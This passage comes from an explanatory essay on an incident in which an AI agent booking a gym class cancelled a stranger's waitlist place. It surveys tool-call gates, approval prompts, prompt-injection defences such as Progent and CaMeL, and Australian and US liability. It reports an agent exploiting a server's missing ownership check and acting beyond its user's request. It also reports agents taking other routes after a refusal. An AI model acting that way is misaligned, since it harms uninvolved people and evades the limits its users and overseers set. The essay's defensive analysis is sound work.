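The September booking gets through because the proxy checks the operation and the member but not the date, and the gym's server doesn't check the date either. To stop it, A has to copy the gym's rule into the proxy by adding a condition to createReservation:

```
and date <= today + 7 days
```

A has to know the rule first and update the proxy whenever the gym changes it. If the gym extends its window to 14 days and A doesn't notice, the proxy will block bookings that the gym allows. If A also allows updateReservation so that the agent can change reminders, the proxy needs a list of permitted fields as well.

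One person can easily keep a few rules up to date for one gym, but this is harder for a company whose agents use dozens of services. A language model could extract the rules from each service's written policy, but it makes mistakes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tried this with the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules could not work as written, so the software had to repair or reject them. For example, one clause required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools the agent needed for authentication.

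### Tests of rules on tool calls

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a flaw much like the gym's in a simulated airline, with no attacker involved. The airline's cancellation tool checked only whether a booking existed, and the rules about which bookings the agent could cancel were in the agent's instructions. Putting four automatic checks in front of the airline's tools raised the share of tasks completed by GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A larger repeat gave nearly the same improvement. A forbidden cancellation would have made the task fail, but when a check blocked it, the agent had another chance to complete the task properly.

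Nearly all of the improvement came from the check on cancellations, which made no mistakes in 161 refusals. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so a user who adds many rules without testing them may mostly block legitimate requests. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test and call the result only suggestive.

Yu and colleagues also tested agents without an attacker, using a small open model that had the policy in its prompt. The model still broke the airline's rules in 66.3% of the calls that changed data, or 36.8% on a looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation. With an automatic gate in front of the tools, the rate fell to 2.6%. Sankar and colleagues ran five small models on similar customer-service tasks, with and without their system, LeanGuard. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without it and none with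 it. Of the calls that LeanGuard stopped, 268 involved something the customer didn't own, which is the mistake that lost the stranger a place at Bird's gym.

Much of the other research concerns prompt injection. In Progent, a 2025 system by Shi and colleagues, a language model drafts a list of permitted calls from the user's request. Progent blocks all other calls, and any addition to the list needs approval. CaMeL, also from 2025, uses separate models to plan the task and to read untrusted data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also attaches information to each value the agent handles and checks that information against rules before each tool call.

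The table gives results without and then with each system. "Nomos" is the gate built by Yu and colleagues.

| System and test | Why agents made forbidden calls | Forbidden calls or successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomos, airline | Their own choices | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes to data | Same or better |
| Nomos, shop | Their own choices | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes to data | Same or better |
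| LeanGuard, customer service | Their own choices | At least 33 calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, read-only agents | Planted instructions | 22.3% → 3.8% of attacks | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Progent, developers' test | Planted instructions | 39.9% → 1.0% of attacks | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, repeat by Yu and colleagues | Planted instructions | 46.5% → 5.6% of attacks | 79.2% → 62.5% |

The loss in completed tasks depends heavily on the rules. LeanGuard's worst result comes from a test in which agents weren't allowed to change anything, so they couldn't do ordinary tasks that required a change. A's proxy would likewise prevent class bookings if it allowed only listClasses. The two results for Progent come from different models and tasks, and Yu and colleagues developed a competing system. Their repeat also covered only 16 ordinary tasks, so the true loss could be from about 4 to 31 percentage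 points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss with CaMeL comparatively modest, whereas Yu and colleagues cite losses of 3 to 32 points, depending on the model.

The success rates against planted instructions may not carry over to agents like Bird's. Planted instructions usually direct an agent to do something unrelated to the user's task, such as paying a thief, but cancelling a stranger's place served Bird's goal of moving up. If a language model drafts the permissions from a request like his, it may allow cancellations for the same reason that the agent tried one. Similarly, Shi and colleagues report that in one set of tests, most of Progent's failures involved harmful tools that resembled legitimate ones and seemed closely related to the user's task.

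CaMeL's separation of user instructions from outside data would not have helped either, because no hostile data misled Bird's agent. Tracking where a value came from is not enough in the invented gym example, since the numbers 5207 and 5209 both come from the gym's server. Somebody still has to write the rule that A may cancel only A's own records. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies.

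A proxy that blocks requests to cancel other members' records works whether the agent is overeager or following a planted instruction. But an overeager agent may try harder to find another route, so the proxy must be the only route to the service.

### A person's approval

An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it. Yue's agent had only an instruction to ask her first, so when that instruction disappeared, nothing stopped the deletions. A's proxy would hold a cancellation even if the agent had forgotten that it needed approval.

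The message to A has to describe what the action will do. "Allow cancelReservation 5209?" is nearly useless, because A probably doesn't know which booking has that number. A better message would be "Give up your place on the waitlist for Thursday's 6 pm spin class? If you rejoin, you will be at the back." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can run any code in the file it names.

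The proxy should write this message from the gym's data, because the agent's own description could be wrong or too reassuring. In LeanGuard, an approval applies only to the exact action the customer saw and works only once. Without these limits, an agent could use A's approval for the spin class to cancel yoga too.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) designs a fuller prompt that includes the relevant policy, the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences. This matters when every step looks harmless. A might approve three cancellations on three different days, each for a good reason, and not realise that the third leaves no classes that week.

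A's approval would not be enough to cancel B's place, so the proxy refuses that request outright.

People also approve things out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment that an outside company ran for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks were shown a clearly dangerous command in one of the prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

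Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. People may be more careful with their own files, though probably not enough to close a gap that large.

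*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in real work. Reviewers' approval rate for code written by agents rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience with it. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

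Asking users for approval less often should help. In a conversation as long as Aikido's, a user who had to approve every call might see dozens of harmless prompts before the one that mattered. If A's proxy holds only cancellations for approval, most bookings will produce no prompt. People may also think more carefully about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though many of the rejected plans may be unhelpful rather than dangerous.

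An agent may keep going after a user refuses a permission request. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit. A's proxy can make the limit clearer by refusing all further cancellations until A starts a new task.

### After an agent finds a flaw

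An agent may still tell its user that it has found a flaw in a service, as Bird's did. The user should first stop the agent on the computer where it runs, since Yue's chat messages had no effect. Logging out of the service, or removing the cookie from the proxy, prevents further requests under the user's name.

The user should then save the chat and the harness's log before restarting anything. When Kirk and Daly reset an OpenClaw agent, it no longer remembered displaying a secret token shortly before. The most useful details are the time, operation, record number and server's reply, which the service operator can use to find the change and possibly reverse it.

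The next step is to report the flaw privately to the gym and its software supplier. If the agent has affected another customer, the report should begin with that, because staff may be able to restore that person's place before the class starts. It should also include a request that staff tell the customer what happened, which apparently nobody did for the person Bird's agent removed.

Having the agent reverse the change can involve more unauthorised requests, as it seems to have done in Bird's case. The user shouldn't repeat the cancellation to check that the flaw is real, because that would put another customer's booking at risk. The supplier can test for the flaw safely with its own accounts.

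## Who is responsible

Reporting the flaw to the gym may get it fixed, but that doesn't determine who is responsible for the stranger's lost place. Bird set the task, OpenClaw's developers supplied the harness, Anthropic provided the model, and the booking software's vendor ran the server that accepted the cancellation. Hayden Delaney, a technology and privacy partner at the law firm Thomsons, named the same four candidates to ABC News, according to The Next Web. He ruled out the agent because "only a legal person can be liable at law" and software isn't one.

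### The argument over blame

Florian Roth blames the user, Bird, for asking for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. Bonk disagrees. According to The Next Web's summary, he argues that AI companies sell agents by showing them booking things, and that users shouldn't have to tell an agent not to hack when they ask it to book a gym class.

Bonk and Roth are arguing about two different requests. Bonk is right about the class, because a member who asks for a booking can expect the agent to make one that the gym allows. Roth has a better case on the waitlist, where an honest receptionist would have told Bird that he couldn't move up. But even there, Bird asked for a result that the gym didn't offer, and he never suggested removing anyone. The ABC report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, calls the removal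 something the agent "was not asked to do", which is true whether the question or the cancellation came first.

TechRadar journalist Graham Barlow puts more of the blame on the booking system, which he thinks should never have been so easy to break. He also writes that agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating", which would make the people who instruct and train them partly responsible too.

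The strongest argument against Bird is that he chose to give an agent his login and broad freedom to act, and he stood to gain from what it did. He also works in AI, and the agent had told him before the waitlist question that it could get past the booking window. In his defence, he did not see the cancellation request before the agent sent it, and he could not have known that the server would accept it.

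OpenClaw's developers decide what the harness permits by default. They could have made it hold risky requests for approval, and a harness can review individual calls, as Claude Code does with its classifier. But a general-purpose harness has no list of which records belong to which gym member. OpenClaw is also free software that users configure themselves, so its developers have less control over each installation than a company that runs an agent as a service has.

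Anthropic's model chose the cancellation, and only Anthropic can change how it trains the model. It had also described Opus 4.6 as "overly agentic" before releasing it. Anthropic could reply that it published this warning and that somebody else's software carried out the model's choices. The point about the software is fair, but few people who want a gym class will read the warning in a system card. The Next Web notes that Anthropic stopped Claude subscribers from using OpenClaw in April because of the cost, so the decision is weak evidence of whether Anthropic considered using the two together unsafe.

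The software supplier could have prevented the harm most easily, by adding an ownership check. The removed member relied on the supplier's server to protect their place, and had no dealings with Bird, OpenClaw or Anthropic. The usual defence, that a missing check doesn't entitle anyone to exploit it, is a good reason to blame whoever does, but it doesn't excuse a business that left its customers unprotected. The gym has a better defence than its supplier, because it rented the software and probably couldn't inspect it.

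The supplier seems to bear the most blame for the cancellation, followed by Anthropic. Bird would have been much more to blame if he had asked for more cancellations after learning how the first one worked, but he asked the agent to reverse it instead.

### Knowledge and Australia's computer offences

A criminal court can't divide blame this way, because it has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular offence. IBTimes UK reports that three offences in Australia's federal Criminal Code cover conduct like the agent's. Unauthorised access to or modification of restricted data carries up to two years in prison, and unauthorised modification that impairs data carries up to ten. All three offences require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised.

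This is hard to prove against Bird. When he asked for a class, he didn't mention the booking window. When he asked about the waitlist, he knew the agent could get past one limit, but that doesn't show he knew it would delete a stranger's place. He learned of the deletion afterwards from the agent's message, which doesn't establish what he knew beforehand.

The agent wrote that it had tested a missing check on "other people's reservations". That message would be strong evidence against a human assistant, who would struggle to claim ignorance after writing it. But a prosecutor can't charge the model, and its message doesn't show what Bird knew. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. He says an agent can't hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor must prove that the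 person or company that deployed it had them. He expects this to be very difficult when the agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

The word "restricted" could also cause a problem. If data counts as restricted only when a control protects it, a defence lawyer could point out that the server had no such control on cancellations. A prosecutor could reply that the gym required a login and refused other requests made in another member's name.

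A prosecutor would have an easier case against a user who tells an agent to cancel the bookings of everyone ahead of them, or who reads that the agent has removed one stranger and then asks it to remove two more. IBTimes UK reports no charges over the gym case, and no Australian police force or regulator had publicly called it an attack.

Hattie was discussing the Medicare portal, where it is much clearer whom to investigate because OpenAI both developed the model and set its task. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". A prosecutor would still have to prove what OpenAI knew or intended, and the company says its models took actions it did not intend.

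The Australian government is considering offences that might avoid this difficulty. *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, an article by Edison that quotes Reuters, describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence for developers who don't take reasonable measures to stop their models causing harm. Another option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of AI safety standards. Edison expects legislation in 2027, and reports that the government hasn't defined how much knowledge or negligence would make a company liable.

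A failure-to-prevent offence would focus on the developer's precautions, such as testing and monitoring. It could matter in cases like Bird's if it covered models that customers run in somebody else's harness. It would address the missing ownership check only if it also applied to companies that supply booking software.

### Recklessness and defective services

Delaney says existing Australian law might apply to a person who acted recklessly or to a company whose service was defective. He told ABC News that this depends on what the user authorised, what risks people could reasonably anticipate, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

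Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so it doesn't require certainty about what the agent will do. Bird had little reason to expect trouble when he first asked for a class, but he had more once the agent had reported a limit that the server didn't enforce. Someone who has read about his case and gives an agent the same freedom would find it harder to call a similar cancellation unforeseeable.

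A claim over a defective service would start from what the business had agreed to provide. Someone who joins a gym's waitlist can reasonably expect the gym to keep the order and not let other members delete that person's entry. If the gym had to compensate the member, it might try to recover the money from its supplier, depending on their contract.

The gym, its supplier and Anthropic all sell services, but Bird was booking a class for himself, and a non-profit foundation gives OpenClaw away. A law that covers only conduct in trade or commerce might therefore miss both Bird, who set the task, and the people who made OpenClaw, the harness. Delaney calls this "the unknown area of liability in Australia".

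The gym case probably won't settle who is responsible, because one waitlist place is worth less than an hour of a lawyer's time. A dispute over a lost medical appointment or a cancelled wedding venue booking would be more likely to reach a court.

### "Without authorization" in the United States

The main federal anti-hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. The court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes the resulting test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may enter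 a part of the computer or may not. The court did not decide whether a written policy can block access in this sense or only a technical barrier can.

At the gym, the early booking looks more like misuse than a break-in, because Bird was entitled to create reservations, although the date broke a policy. Cancelling a stranger's reservation is harder to classify. If only technical barriers count, Bird had access, because the server accepted the request. If access depends on what members are entitled to do, the reservation was off limits whether or not the server checked who owned it.

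A service may also object to an agent that a user has invited. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had let another company into their accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' permission wasn't enough once Facebook had told the company to stop.

Amazon relied on similar reasoning when it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon in a customer's account. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. In the court's view, Amazon's customers could not authorise Perplexity on Amazon's behalf.

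Stockopedia reported that, on appeal, one judge suggested by analogy that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then entered Amazon's computers, and another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban because of how the assistant works. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser on the user's computer loads an Amazon page, and the assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for it to carry out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant itself couldn't be the one accessing Amazon because it is "a tool, not a person" under the statute.

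The court decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity didn't need permission for that. It therefore didn't decide whether a user's permission is enough when the service objects. It was also reluctant to stretch a criminal law so that it could expose ordinary users to prosecution. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's warning that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The ruling leaves other claims open, including claims for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence).

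MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) describes a hearing on 20 November at which the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. On 1 December, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026), the judge removed parts of the lawsuit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them. The August ruling depended on which computers contacted Amazon's, so these claims may have survived because the assistant works differently on those devices.

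The facts differ from the gym case in ways that matter legally.

| | Amazon and Perplexity | Bird's gym |
|---|---|---|
| Did the service object? | Yes, with a letter and technical blocks | No objection reported before the cancellation |
| What did the user want? | To shop in the user's own account | To move up a waitlist |
| Whose records did the agent change? | The user's own | A stranger's |
| What was wrong, according to the complaint? | The agent was there at all | The server accepted a request it should have refused |

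Amazon would object to Comet even if every purchase were correct. A gym might not object to agents but still not want one member to cancel another's place. Amazon's claim also concerned obtaining information under the CFAA, with losses of at least $5,000, whereas the main harm at the gym was the deletion of a record worth a few dollars.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an American court would probably treat Bird, rather than Anthropic, as having accessed the gym's server. OpenClaw normally runs on the user's computer, and the model developer sends instructions back to it, much as Perplexity's servers do. But the claim also requires intentional access. Both could therefore avoid liability, the model developer because it didn't access the server and the user because he didn't intend the access that caused the harm.

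WSGR Data Advisor recommends that companies avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. This may reduce a company's legal risk, but it doesn't make a wrongful cancellation less likely, and it may leave the user as the only person to sue.

### Terms of service

Services can also rely on contract law. In comments included in McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points to a footnote in which the court says Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. A service generally doesn't have to prove that a customer knew about a breach of contract, so contract law avoids the difficulty Hattie describes. A gym whose terms forbid interfering with other members' bookings could suspend a member whose agent did so.

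Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that people who sent Meta's assistant, Muse, to shop on Amazon in September saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can't see users' passwords.

Goldman worries that if every website could set legally binding barriers this way, people would face serious liability for ordinary activities unless they checked each site's terms. But he sees why the law might respect Amazon's clearly stated wishes. In the gym case, a term against cancelling other people's bookings would be much less objectionable than a ban on all agents, because no member needs that power. Even with such a term, the removed member would have no contract claim against Bird, since their contracts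 are with the gym.

### The Australian Signals Directorate's advice

The Australian Signals Directorate responded to the gym case on 11 August with advice on preventing similar incidents, but did not assign blame. It told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those involving third-party services or other users.

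Most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk, so the first part of this advice might not have stopped Bird. The recommendation about other users fits his case much better, because he could at least have said no if the agent had needed his approval to cancel somebody else's place.

ASD told organisations that run online services to consider that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities "at speed and scale". These organisations can also use AI to defend themselves, for example by analysing and prioritising threats. ASD recommended that software developers, particularly those who build websites and online services, adopt security practices suited to their size and risk, scan for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. The gym's server already had authentication but lacked authorisation, which ASD's notice doesn't mention by name.

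The notice refers readers to ASD's longer guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, for the risk that an agent pursues its goal in ways the user didn't intend. The notice has no separate instructions for companies that train models or build harnesses, though its general advice to software developers could cover them. According to The Next Web, ASD also warned this year that accountability becomes harder when a decision passes through a chain of models, tools and services, as Bird's request did.

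### The person who lost the place

According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have contacted the removed member. Bird had only a user ID, so he probably couldn't have written to the member himself. The supplier could have matched the ID to an account, and the gym presumably had contact details.

In its notice, ASD doesn't ask anyone to inform people harmed by an agent. The mandatory reporting that Australia is considering might not help either, because it would apply to AI companies, and Anthropic may not have known about the cancellation until the press did. A member who doesn't know why they lost their place can't ask for it back, complain to the gym or make any of the legal claims Delaney describes.
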